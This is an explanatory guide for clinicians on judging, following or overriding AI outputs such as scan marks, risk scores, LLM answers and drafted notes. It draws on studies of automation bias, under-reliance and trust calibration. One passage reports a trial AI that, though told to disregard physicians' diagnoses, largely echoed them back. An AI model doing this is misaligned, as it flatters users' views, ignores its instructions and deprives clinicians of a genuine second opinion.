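# Clinician skills for working with AI: overriding its outputs and handling patients' trust in it

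## The clinician's task when AI enters the consultation

Clinicians use artificial intelligence (AI) to read scans, score a patient's risk of getting worse, answer clinical questions and write up notes. An AI output is anything the software produces about a patient's care, such as a finding, risk score, diagnosis, recommendation or passage of text. The clinician has to decide what to do with it and answer for that decision. The American Medical Association (AMA) reported in *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* that 81% of US physicians used AI in their work in 2026, up from 38% in 2023. The survey's 1,692 respondents took part voluntarily, according to The ASCO Post's *AMA Survey Finds Rapid Growth in Physician AI Adoption*, so the results may over-represent keen users. Patients use AI too, and some ask a chatbot about their results before an appointment.

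Suppose a man of 62 has a chest CT for a cough that will not clear. The hospital's software marks a 7 mm nodule in his right lung as suspicious. The radiologist finds the same nodule, at the same size, on a scan from four years earlier and reports it as benign, noting that the software had flagged it. That evening the report appears on the hospital's patient portal. The man pastes it into a chatbot, reads that a suspicious nodule can mean lung cancer, and goes to his family doctor two days later expecting a biopsy.

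The case is invented, but situations like it are common. Sodhi-Kalra, Jha and Digumarthy (2026), in *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT*, compared a nodule-detection tool with radiologists' reports on 650 scans at their Boston hospital and found at least one discrepancy in 84% of them. US law now requires hospitals to give patients immediate access to their records, and patients often see a radiology report before any clinician can explain it. This problem prompted the trial in *Psychological Impact of AI-Simplified Brain MRI Reports*. In *Patients and Caregivers Leveraging AI to Improve Their Health Care Journey*, a woman describes using ChatGPT to understand her husband's MRI report while they waited for the specialist.

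This case involves three tasks that call for different skills. The first is to judge the software's output and decide whether the nodule is suspicious, given what the software is good at and what the old scan shows. The second is to explain that judgement to the man, including why a doctor set the software's warning aside. The third is to deal with what he already believes, which he got from a chatbot that was never given the scan. Even if the radiologist's judgement is sound, the man can still go home convinced that the hospital has missed a cancer. The explaining also falls to someone else, the family doctor, who may never have seen the software's mark.

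### Kinds of clinical AI, and what overriding them looks like

An override is a clinician's decision, after considering an AI output, to act differently from what it recommends. A radiologist who never opens the software's marks is ignoring them rather than overriding them. The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out the EU AI Act's requirement that people who oversee a high-risk AI system, including clinicians, be able to "disregard, override or reverse" its output.

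*Understanding the AI Wave* (Biro and Salvador, 2025), a brief for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), sorts medical AI by how it works: rule-based systems, traditional machine learning, and the deep learning behind most recent advances. In practice, sorting by type of output is more useful to clinicians, because the type of output determines what overriding it involves.

AI image readers mark abnormalities on scans. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports on LungIMPACT, a trial of a program called qXR in five English hospital trusts. qXR looks for 29 types of finding on a chest X-ray and sends a marked-up copy to the hospital's image archive. The radiologist overrides it by writing a report that leaves out something it marked or describes something it missed. A radiologist can also accept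 a finding but correct its details. In one of the Boston scans, the tool measured a hazy nodule at 8 mm and the radiologist put it at 5 mm.

Risk scores and alerts come from clinical decision support systems, which Bogdanffy, Mundzic and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Clinician Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Primary Care*, define as systems that use algorithms to generate specific clinical recommendations. Some use fixed rules and others use machine learning. A typical one warns that a patient may be developing sepsis. Clinicians overcall the AI when they judge the risk to be higher than its score, and undercall it when they judge the risk to be lower. They usually override an alert with a click and a reason chosen from a menu. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, a study of a blood-pressure alert for people with kidney disease, clinicians overrode 742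 of 1,243 alerts. In 650 of those overrides, the reason they chose was that they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient, so most were postponing the decision and only some were rejecting the advice.

An assistant built on a large language model (LLM), a system trained on text to answer in fluent prose, may make many claims in one response. A doctor who asks what could explain a rash and a fever might get a dozen, spread over several paragraphs. She might take one suggestion, discard two and never look into the rest. These overrides often go unnoticed because no alert fires and the doctor may not record them.

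Note-writing tools listen to the consultation and draft the record, and related tools draft replies to patients' messages. Clinicians override these tools by editing the drafts. They accept any sentence they leave unchanged, and a missing sentence is harder to spot than a wrong one. The AMA found that physicians most often use AI to summarise research and write documentation, so the everyday override is probably a correction to a draft rather than a disagreement over a cancer diagnosis.

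### Reliance and trust

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice without enough checking, even against contrary evidence. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small study that used written cases instead of real patients, gives an example. The participants, mostly nurses, accepted half of the incorrect recommendations even though they had given them lower trust ratings on average.

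Under-reliance is the opposite failure, in which clinicians reject correct AI advice that would have improved their decision. Researchers call it algorithm aversion when it comes from a general distrust of algorithms. *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo* notes that this aversion can set in after people see an algorithm make a mistake. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, there were 1,384 instances where a dermatologist's answer was wrong and the AI's was right. The dermatologists switched to the AI's answer in only 139 of them, about 10%.

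Appropriate reliance means following AI advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. For example, a radiologist relies on the software appropriately when she accepts its mark on a nodule she had overlooked and dismisses its mark on an ordinary blood vessel. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) reviews several ways to measure this, including one that uses two rates. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which a person who started out wrong switched to the AI's correct answer. Relative self-reliance is the share in which a person who started out right kept their answer despite incorrect advice. The dermatologists scored 10% on relative AI reliance and 86% on relative self-reliance, so they usually resisted incorrect advice but rarely used correct advice to fix their own errors. Researchers have not yet agreed on which measures are valid across fields.

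All of these terms describe behavior, whereas trust is an attitude, and the nurses show that the two can differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* entry also separates trust from trustworthiness, which is a property of the person or thing being trusted. A radiologist's confidence in a nodule detector does not make it more accurate. The entry further distinguishes justified trust, which rests on good evidence, from well-grounded trust, whose object really is trustworthy. A hospital that buys a tool because of excellent published results has justified trust in it, but that trust is not well-grounded if the tool does badly on the hospital's own scanners.

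Most philosophers would say that people rely on machines rather than trust them. If an alarm clock breaks, its owner is disappointed but not betrayed. On this view, the radiologist relies on the software, while the patient trusts the radiologist. Clinical papers use "trust" for both, which does little harm as long as readers remember that a patient who learns his doctor passed on an AI output without reading it has grounds to feel let down by the doctor.

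Trust calibration means matching a clinician's or patient's trust in an AI system to its reliability on the task at hand. The same program can be good at one task and poor at another. When experts reviewed the LungIMPACT films on which the qXR software and the report disagreed, they upheld 1,935 of qXR's 4,762 marks for signs of fluid around the lung, or 41%. For enlargement of the hilum, the root of the lung where the airways and blood vessels enter, they upheld 186 of 3,183, or 6%. A radiologist with calibrated trust would believe qXR's fluid marks much more readily than its hilum marks, but would still check both.

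She could not do this without some AI literacy, which is knowing how AI systems work, where they fail and how to check what they produce. It includes knowing that clearance by the US Food and Drug Administration does not guarantee that a tool will perform well locally. Sodhi-Kalra and colleagues draw that lesson from their own scans, which a cleared tool had processed.

### Why an override rate proves little

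The AI can be right or wrong, and the clinician can follow or override it, which gives four cases. The LungIMPACT trial provides numbers for these cases. It mainly tested whether moving AI-flagged X-rays up the reporting queue would speed up diagnosis, which it did not. But the people reporting the X-rays could see the AI's marks throughout, so the trial also recorded how often they disagreed with it. The table covers the 558 patients who turned out to have lung cancer and counts the AI as right if it marked the X-ray as abnormal.

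| | Clinician's report agrees with the AI | Clinician's report differs from the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI right** | Appropriate reliance: 450 patients, median 38 days to diagnosis | Under-reliance: 53 patients, 106 days |
| **AI wrong** | Shared error, and automation bias if the clinician checked too little: 33 patients, 177 days | Appropriate reliance: 22 patients, 50 days |

The labels only roughly fit the numbers. A film counted as abnormal if the software marked anything, so some of the 53 may have had a mark unrelated to the tumour. Woznitza and colleagues also know of only a few cases in which the reporter had made a definite error. Agreement is weaker evidence of reliance than it looks, since a clinician may have reached the same answer alone. In 89% of the cases where the AI was correct in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, an experiment outside medicine, participants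 had chosen the same answer before seeing the AI's.

Among these 558 patients, the report and the software disagreed 75 times, and the software was right in 53 of those cases, so overriding it looks unwise. But overriding seems reasonable across all 93,326 X-rays in the trial, because experts re-read 26,505 of the films with a disagreement and found nothing to act on in 21,511 (81%). (The paper's abstract gives 6,750 disagreements with an actionable finding, but its own breakdown adds up to 4,994. The difference is exactly the 1,756 disagreements that nobody re-read.) The reporters and the software were the same in both counts, but the first count included only patients with cancer, and nobody reading an X-ray knows yet which patients those are.

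Clinicians with the same override rate can make very different numbers of errors. Suppose a tool gives yes-or-no answers and is right in 90 cases out of 100, and a clinician overrides it in 10 of the 100, a rate of 10%. If she overrides the 10 wrong answers, she makes no errors. If she overrides 10 right answers instead, she makes 20 errors, twice as many as if she had always followed the tool.

Published studies vary just as widely. In Boston, radiologists' reports differed from the AI on 546 scans, and a senior radiologist who reviewed the discrepancies sided with the original report in all but two. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography* (Goh, Du and colleagues, 2025) reports that four consultant radiologists in Singapore and an AI disagreed on 319 mammogram readings, and the AI was right in 174 of them. The two studies used different tools, examined different organs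 and had different ways of deciding who was right. The Singapore team confirmed every cancer by biopsy, and confirmed the other cases by biopsy or two years without a cancer diagnosis. In Boston, a radiologist decided whether other radiologists had been correct, which is a less rigorous test and probably made them look more accurate.

Drug alerts, most of them older and rule-based, have the longest record of overrides. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, gathered 23 studies in which clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts. Reviewers judged from 29% to 100% of those overrides appropriate. A high override rate can reflect poor alerts. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, only 28 of 382 alerts were clinically relevant, although the researchers had deliberately chosen drugs whose alerts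 doctors often dismissed. A rate near zero could come from an excellent tool or from clinicians who click "accept" without reading. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* advises managers to look also at the reasons clinicians give, how quickly they respond and what happens to patients afterwards.

### From deciding to reviewing

Biro and Salvador describe the clinician's role as moving "from decision-maker to AI reviewer". Clinicians used to produce the diagnosis or the letter themselves. Now, on this account, software proposes one and the clinician accepts, rejects or revises it before it reaches the patient. The hope is to combine the software's efficiency with human judgement. The main concern in the AHRQ brief is that this depends on people reviewing carefully and consistently, and research on automation in other fields gives reasons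 to doubt that they will. People monitor a system less closely when it rarely fails, stop searching once they have a plausible answer, and scrutinise an output less when it confirms what they already suspected. Time pressure makes over-reliance worse. Hospitals often buy these tools to save time, but careful review uses up some of the time saved.

The phrase "AI reviewer" overstates how much the clinician's role has changed so far. The brief's own list of key points is milder, describing clinicians as moving from being the sole decision-makers to taking AI output into account. The stronger wording suits note-writing and drafted messages, where a text exists before the clinician writes anything, but it suits scan-reading less well. The Boston radiologists could see the AI's results, yet their reports differed from them five times out of six. Sodhi-Kalra and colleagues concluded that many of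 the radiologists probably read the scans without relying on the AI.

Reviewing AI output also requires skills that routine reviewing may weaken. The radiologist in the opening case could overrule the software because she could read the old and new scans herself. Biro and Salvador warn that a radiologist who always works with AI may slowly lose the ability, or the confidence, to read a scan without it. They also suggest that a doctor who has software write the notes may remember less about the patient, because people retain what they write better than what they read. In the AMA survey, 88% of physicians worried about losing skills.

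## How clinicians misjudge AI advice

Even clinicians whose skills are intact misjudge AI advice, sometimes following it when it is wrong and sometimes rejecting it when it is right. Most of the evidence comes from vignette studies, experiments in which clinicians respond to written cases instead of real patients. Because the researchers know the right answer to every case, they can see who followed wrong advice and who ignored advice that could have helped.

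### Where the errors come from

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. If the software has already marked the radiologist's 7 mm nodule when she opens the scan, she starts from "suspicious" and needs a reason to move away from it. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, the researcher Xu reports that people deferred more to an AI recommendation when they saw it first. Physicians did too, especially when an LLM's explanation came first.

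Confirmation bias can make clinicians less critical of AI advice that supports a hunch they already have. A doctor who suspects pneumonia will probably check an AI output of "pneumonia" less closely than one of "heart failure". The agreement feels like a second opinion, even if she and the software both misread the same shadow on the X-ray. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* describes radiology residents who rated mammograms, saw an AI's output and then reconsidered. Sometimes residents kept their rating and changed only their confidence. They said this was mainly because they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement, so the AI's output may have reassured them without making them look again.

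Clinicians under time pressure are tempted to accept AI advice without checking it. In an editorial, Rohan Khera of Yale and colleagues predicted that this pressure would worsen automation bias in practice, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. Direct tests of this prediction on clinicians are hard to find.

Fluent wording may add to the problem. A junior colleague who is unsure usually sounds unsure, but an LLM can word a wrong answer as confidently as a right one. Xu's finding about explanations fits this, but to isolate the effect of fluency, researchers would have to vary the wording of the advice without changing its content.

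A visible mistake can push clinicians the other way, into algorithm aversion. Suppose the radiologist sees the software mark an ordinary blood vessel as a nodule. She may see this as a beginner's mistake and discount the software's next ten marks, including one on a real tumour. Clinicians can learn little from one mistake about how often a tool is wrong. Software also fails at some tasks people find easy, so a silly error on a blood vessel is weak evidence about its performance on tumours.

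Some wrong decisions come from gaps in knowledge rather than bias. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) notes that these gaps contribute to diagnostic errors about as much as cognitive biases do. A doctor who has never seen a disease has no good way to tell a right suggestion about it from a wrong one, however carefully she thinks.

### How far experience protects

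If knowledge matters this much, experienced clinicians should be harder to mislead. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known test of this. In it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions presented as coming from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

When the AI suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists rated 20% correctly, moderately experienced ones 25% and very experienced ones 46%. The comparison doesn't include unaided readings, so the drop combines the harm from wrong suggestions with any benefit from right ones.

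Later studies confirm the effect on beginners but are more reassuring about experts. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at brain scans with and without AI marks, some of which pointed to aneurysms that were not there. Inexperienced readers called 19 of 30 readings unremarkable without the false marks, but only 7 of 30 with them. Very experienced readers called 19 of 30 unremarkable both times.

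Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, found a similar split among 20 radiology residents. Each resident read 15 written breast-imaging cases with an AI estimate of the cancer risk, which was deliberately wrong about half the time. Early-stage residents chose the right management in 77% of cases when the estimate was right and 45% when it was wrong, while advanced residents did so in 91% and 89%. The early-stage residents were somewhat suspicious of the wrong estimates, giving them a median confidence of 3 out of 5 against 4 for the right ones, but they often followed them anyway.

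These advanced residents did better than the specialists in the mammogram experiment, although many of the specialists had more years of experience. One likely reason is that the errors were easier to spot. The wrong estimates differed from the right ones by 33 to 80 percentage points, and the residents read descriptions of the findings rather than finding them on an image. An expert can reject a 10% cancer risk beside a textbook description of a tumour more easily than a slightly wrong score on a blurry film. General knowledge of AI may not be enough either, since physicians with AI-literacy training still followed erroneous advice in a trial that Sánchez reviews.

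### Explanations that fail to expose a bad model

Developers often try to help clinicians by showing why the software reached its answer. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested this in 2023 with 457 hospital clinicians, who judged whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the university's account of the study, report that a reasonably accurate model raised the clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 percentage points. The gain rose to 4.4 points when they also saw a heatmap highlighting the parts of the X-ray that the model used.

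The team had also built models with deliberate flaws, including one that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. According to AuntMinnieEurope, accuracy fell from 73% without AI to 61.7% with a biased model and 63.9% with a biased model plus heatmap. The small difference between the last two could be due to chance, even though the heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. Two-thirds of the participants had not known that AI could be biased against particular groups of patients, and a heatmap is little help to someone who is not looking for that kind of failure.

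Explanations can also add little when the model is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviews an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heatmap explanation. The gain from adding the heatmap was too small to distinguish from chance.

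### Citations and the CORA study

A heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced a model's output, but the clinician has to interpret it. A citation seems more useful because the clinician can read the source and check the claim. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested how physicians use citations from CORA, an LLM system that searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, chooses an answer and cites the passages it is based on.

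Forty-six physicians in dermatology, from 21 countries, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 736 decisions. They first answered each question alone, then saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and kept or changed their own. The invitation did not mention that CORA would sometimes be wrong.

Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% unaided to 82.6% with CORA. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed level and one got worse. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones, while 498 answers were right both times and 105 were wrong both times. No comparison group got a second look at the questions without CORA, so some of the gain may come from thinking again.

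Chanda and colleagues used the two rates from the first section to measure how physicians treated good and bad advice. Physicians switched to CORA's answer in 110 of the 171 decisions where they started out wrong and CORA was right, a relative AI reliance of 64.3%. They kept their own answer in 31 of the 48 decisions where they started out right and CORA was wrong, a relative self-reliance of 64.6%. Ideally both rates would be 100%. A physician who always copied CORA would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second.

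Physicians changed 23 right answers to wrong ones overall, but only 17 of these (48 minus 31) were in the self-reliance group, which includes only cases where CORA was wrong. In the other six, CORA was right, so the physician had agreed with it and then switched to a wrong answer. Chanda and colleagues do not explain these six cases. They may have been slips, or the citations may have seemed so weak that the physician began to doubt a right answer.

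Both rates changed sharply with the physician's view of the citations:

| | She judged at least one citation supportive | She judged none supportive | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CORA right, physician wrong at first:** switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 110 of 171 (64.3%) |
| **CORA wrong, physician right at first:** kept her own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) | 31 of 48 (64.6%) |

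When CORA was wrong, physicians almost always kept their own answer if its citations looked irrelevant, but they gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases when the citations looked supportive.

They had good reason to take support seriously. On the 192 questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of them saw support for its answer and 65.8% when most did not. The danger comes from a passage that covers the right disease and drug but doesn't establish the answer. It looks like proof, and a reader who has checked it feels she has done her job.

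It is less certain that the citations caused the physicians to switch to CORA's answer. The physicians rated the support themselves, and nobody assigned supportive or unsupportive citations at random. They also rated it after seeing CORA's answer, so a physician who was already starting to agree with that answer may have read the passages more generously. Physicians who knew little about the topic might have been more likely both to see support and to switch. The numbers are also small, and the 95% confidence interval around 8 of 23 runs from 17% to 53%.

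Other work makes a causal effect plausible. Chanda and colleagues point to two experiments. In one, citations raised non-experts' stated trust in LLM answers even when the citations were random. In the other, heatmaps made radiologists defer faster to diagnoses, whether they were right or wrong. Chanda and colleagues propose testing for the effect by pairing right and wrong answers with citations that support the answer, merely match its topic, or contradict it.

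### Learning from what happens to patients

A clinician might still hope to discover a tool's mistakes from her patients' results. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, using an invented disease and drug so that no participant could draw on prior knowledge. In their first experiment, 105 physicians saw 60 fictitious patients one at a time. The researchers labelled 30 patients as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as having low sensitivity, and attributed the labels to an AI. The physicians decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

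The labels did not predict how well the drug worked, since 70% of patients in both groups recovered with it and 20% without it. Yet the physicians treated 89% of the "high" patients and only 56% of the "low" ones, so on average about 13 of the 30 "low" patients went without a drug that worked just as well for them. Afterwards, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100, giving it 69.5 for the "high" group and 51 for the "low" group. The correct rating was 50 for both groups (70 minus 20).

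In the second experiment the drug did nothing, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. Another 118 physicians treated 78% of the "high" patients and 37% of the "low" ones. They rated the drug's effectiveness at 67.6 for the "high" patients and 47.2 for the "low" ones, when the right answer was 0 for both.

Physicians can only notice that a drug is useless by comparing treated patients with untreated ones. In the second experiment, the average physician left only six or seven of the 30 "high" patients untreated and saw about 16 of the treated ones recover. The label had influenced whom physicians treated, and this limited what they could learn. No single patient could expose the error either, because a "low" patient who recovers does not contradict the label. The physicians therefore never saw the kind of blunder that puts people off an algorithm. Physicians in the first experiment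 rated the AI's reliability at 3.65 out of 5 on average.

Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to the AI may have been sensible, since the physicians had only a label and an outcome to go on and nobody told them whether the AI had passed any tests. Their deference doesn't necessarily mean that doctors ignore evidence. This defense is weaker for the final ratings than for the treatment decisions, because the physicians gave those ratings after seeing 60 outcomes. The effect may also have little to do with AI. The same team had earlier found the same pattern among internet users given an incorrect classification that it had not explicitly presented as AI-based, so doctors might be just as slow to question a bad label from a colleague or a guideline.

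### A copilot during the consultation

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) describes an experiment closer to ordinary practice. Thirteen family doctors from Madrid's regional health service each held 20 spoken consultations with patients played by an LLM, using 40 deliberately difficult cases. In 140 randomly chosen consultations out of the 260, a copilot listened and displayed possible diagnoses and questions to ask. In the other 120, the copilot still generated suggestions, but the doctor didn't see them.

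Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses. After statistical adjustment, the list included the right one in 62.3% of consultations without the copilot and 74.6% of those with it. The doctor's first choice was right in 47.8% without it and 57% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Consultations with the copilot lasted about 35 seconds longer.

The background suggestions were very useful for measuring over-reliance. The copilot's leading suggestion was wrong in 51 of the aided consultations, and the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 29 of them (57%). Some of these matches may not reflect automation bias, because a hard case can lead a doctor and a computer to the same mistake. The copilot was also wrong in 47 of the unaided consultations, and doctors who had never seen its suggestion made the same mistake in 19 of them (40%). After adjustment, seeing the suggestion added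 17 percentage points to the shared errors, with a confidence interval from 3 points fewer to 37 points more. On these figures, over-reliance is likely but not certain, and its size is very unclear.

Some of the other results are weaker than they look. The copilot appeared to raise accuracy by 44 points on the hardest quarter of cases and lower it by 8 points on the easiest, but Cusacovich and colleagues ranked difficulty by how the unaided doctors in the same trial had done. A case that those doctors solved by luck therefore counts as easy and makes the aided group look worse. The copilot also seemed to help less when a doctor had held more consultations in the previous two hours, which would fit the worry about time pressure but could be chance. The copilot's maker, Medsys AI, is among the authors' affiliations.

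### Correct advice that clinicians reject

In the CORA study, physicians lost more correct answers by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice. They rejected a correct answer from CORA in 61 of 171 cases (36%) and gave up their own correct answer for a wrong one from CORA in 17 of 48. CORA's answer was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), so the physicians would have scored higher by always copying it than they did by using their judgement (82.6%). They would have reached 94% if they had accepted only its good advice and all of it.

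Physicians also rejected correct answers more often when they saw no support in the citations (33 of 50) than when they saw support (28 of 121). This caution made them miss good advice more often than it protected them from bad advice. In 75 decisions, the physician saw no support and either she or CORA was right, but not both. CORA was right in 50 of these. Physicians kept their own answer in 56, and they were wrong in 33 of those and right in 23.

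That does not mean a doctor should act on a claim she cannot verify. In a clinic, she could treat an unsupported answer as a reason to look the question up, which the participants were told not to do. The physicians also compare well with the dermatologists in the first section, who switched to the AI's correct answer in only 10% of the cases they had got wrong.

In the copilot trial, the copilot's leading suggestion was right in 89 aided consultations, and the family doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 73 of them (82%). The other 16 only roughly show how often doctors rejected correct advice, because they may include cases where the doctor listed the right diagnosis second or third. Unaided doctors, who didn't see the copilot's suggestions, matched a correct one in 47 of 73 consultations (64%), so seeing the suggestion probably helped.

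Sánchez reviews a trial with a wider gap, in which physicians who could use GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, barely above the 74% of those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Physicians rejecting good advice could explain part of the gap between them and GPT-4 alone, and so could physicians asking poor questions that didn't produce good answers.

Under-reliance is harder to notice than over-reliance. When a radiologist follows a false mark and orders a needless biopsy, the error can be traced to the mark. But a tumour missed because she dismissed a correct mark looks like an ordinary miss unless someone checks what the software flagged. Experience may make this error more likely. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues warn that senior clinicians can dismiss a correct alert because it conflicts with an impression they have already formed. The advanced residents in their experiment resisted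 wrong estimates very well, but the experiment could not distinguish careful re-evaluation from simply ignoring the AI.

### What vignette studies cannot show about real clinics

Researchers decide how often the AI in a vignette study is wrong. In the mammogram experiment, 12 of the last 40 suggestions were wrong, and the breast-imaging residents saw wrong estimates about half the time. A hospital tool may be wrong far less often on the cases that matter. Clinicians might then check it less closely and catch a smaller share of its errors than in an experiment, even if they make fewer mistakes in total.

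Participants also have less information than a doctor at work, who can examine the patient again, ask a colleague or wait for a blood test, and may correct a wrong first diagnosis within a day. In this respect, experiments probably exaggerate the harm that bad advice does. But the physicians in the CORA study had to judge every cited passage before they could move on, while a busy doctor may never open the sources. Her decisions also affect a patient, which may make her more careful or more inclined to defer.

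Some areas of practice have no experiments that expose clinicians to deliberately wrong AI suggestions. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, found none that had done this with sonographers during a live ultrasound scan. Its warnings about automation bias are based on evidence from mammography, chest X-rays and pathology.

Trials with real patients measure how well clinicians and AI perform together, rather than how well clinicians judge the AI's advice. In MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial of 105,934 women that Sánchez reviews, screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading by two radiologists. But the reported outcomes, such as cancers, recalls and workload, do not show how often a radiologist followed a wrong output or dismissed a right one.

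## Deciding whether to follow or override an AI output

Clinicians sometimes follow AI outputs that are wrong and sometimes override ones that are right, so telling them to trust AI less would prevent some mistakes and cause others. They need a way to work out whether they or the AI are more likely to be right about a particular patient. The six steps below synthesize research on diagnosis, probability and human-AI decisions. They are not an established protocol, and no trial has tested them as a set.

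1. Form a judgement and note it down.
2. Check what information the AI had, and whether the patient resembles the people its developers tested it on.
3. Find the exact point of disagreement.
4. Compare how reliable each side is at this task.
5. Look for the finding that would settle the matter.
6. Act, or ask a colleague.

If the clinician and the AI agree and the inputs look sound, she can usually stop after the second step.

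### Who should look first

The clinician forms her own view first because people defer more to advice they see early, as Xu's research suggested. Without a view of her own, she also cannot tell whether she disagrees with the output. The note can be very short, and the radiologist in the opening case might write "nodule, benign, same size four years ago".

Yet a trial that compared the two orders directly slightly favoured showing physicians the AI's output first. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 US physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4 set up for collaboration. Twenty-seven saw the AI's diagnoses and its suggested next steps before answering. The other 43 answered first, using ordinary resources such as Google, then pasted the case and their answers into the system, read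 its reply and decided whether to revise.

Physicians scored 85% on average when the AI went first and 82% when they went first, a difference that could be due to chance. The clinician-first group had averaged 75% before consulting the AI. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would matter most to a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9% higher (confidence interval 1.1% to 16%). In the 146 clinician-first cases, the score for these parts rose in 52 and fell in 12 after physicians consulted the AI.

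Two features of the trial weaken the case for AI-first. The AI alone averaged 87%, higher than either group, so any arrangement that made physicians defer to it more would probably have raised their scores. The same deference to a weaker tool would do harm. The physicians who went first also gave the AI their diagnoses. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's own list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of the cases where it had received them and 3% of those where it had not, even though it was instructed to disregard them. Physicians who went first therefore often got their own ideas back instead of a second opinion.

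A clinician can avoid both problems by writing down her view outside the AI tool and then giving the AI only the facts of the case. The trial was not designed to test this approach. With an AI that marks up scans, she can read the scan with the marks hidden and then switch them on.

Other studies do not settle whether clinicians should form their own view before seeing the AI's output. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) compared physicians who reached a diagnosis before seeing the AI's evidence with physicians who had the AI beside them throughout. Accuracy rose by similar amounts in both groups, but the final diagnoses of physicians who had reached a diagnosis first matched the AI's more closely. They may have been accepting good corrections, but the result shows that forming a view first does not guarantee an independent final diagnosis.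 Liu and colleagues' meta-analysis of 52 healthcare studies, summarised in *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, found that clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when the clinician or the AI handed over to the other.

Software designers decide much of this before the clinician opens the program. Brunyé, Mitroff and Elmore (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and computer-aided diagnosis in diagnostic decisions*, pose five questions for them and for researchers:

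- What type of information should the AI give, and in what format?
- When should it appear?
- How do explanations of the AI's answer affect diagnostic decisions?
- How does AI influence automation bias and complacency?
- What are the risks of losing skills through reliance on it?

They report that delayed marks, or marks the clinician can switch on and off, may work better than immediate ones. UCLA Health's *Researchers pose five guiding questions to improve the use of artificial intelligence* adds that a delay may help physicians keep their diagnostic skills, because they engage more fully with the case. The questions are a research agenda, but a hospital could also put them to a vendor before buying a tool. If the tool shows its marks as soon as a scan opens and offers no way to hide them, the radiologist will struggle to form an independent view.

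### Checking the inputs and locating the disagreement

Next, the clinician checks what information the AI had. In the opening case, the software analysed one scan and did not have the one from four years earlier. A risk score may also leave out information in a letter from another hospital, or something the patient mentioned ten minutes ago.

An AI system can also misread information it has. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI described a patient with a temperature of 99.6°F (37.6°C) as having a fever, although the usual US cut-off is 100.4°F. When a physician pointed this out, the AI agreed. The system also gave different physicians different diagnoses for the same case, so an LLM's answer is only one of several it might have given.

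The clinician then asks whether the results from testing the tool apply to her patient. Almost every patient is unusual in some way, so she should be able to say why a difference would matter. For example, if a tool estimates the risk of serious illness partly from a fast pulse, it may score a patient on a beta blocker too low, because the drug slows the heart and can hide that sign.

Once the radiologist has checked the inputs, she can narrow down the disagreement. Her reading and the software's output both show a 7 mm nodule. They differ only on whether it is suspicious, which depends largely on whether it has grown, and she can look that up.

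Sometimes a doctor accepts an AI's risk estimate but disagrees about how much risk justifies treatment. Suppose a sepsis alert fires at a risk of 10% or more. The software and the doctor both estimate a patient's risk at 15%, but the doctor would not start treatment below 20%. Another blood test might not resolve this disagreement, since the two estimates already match.

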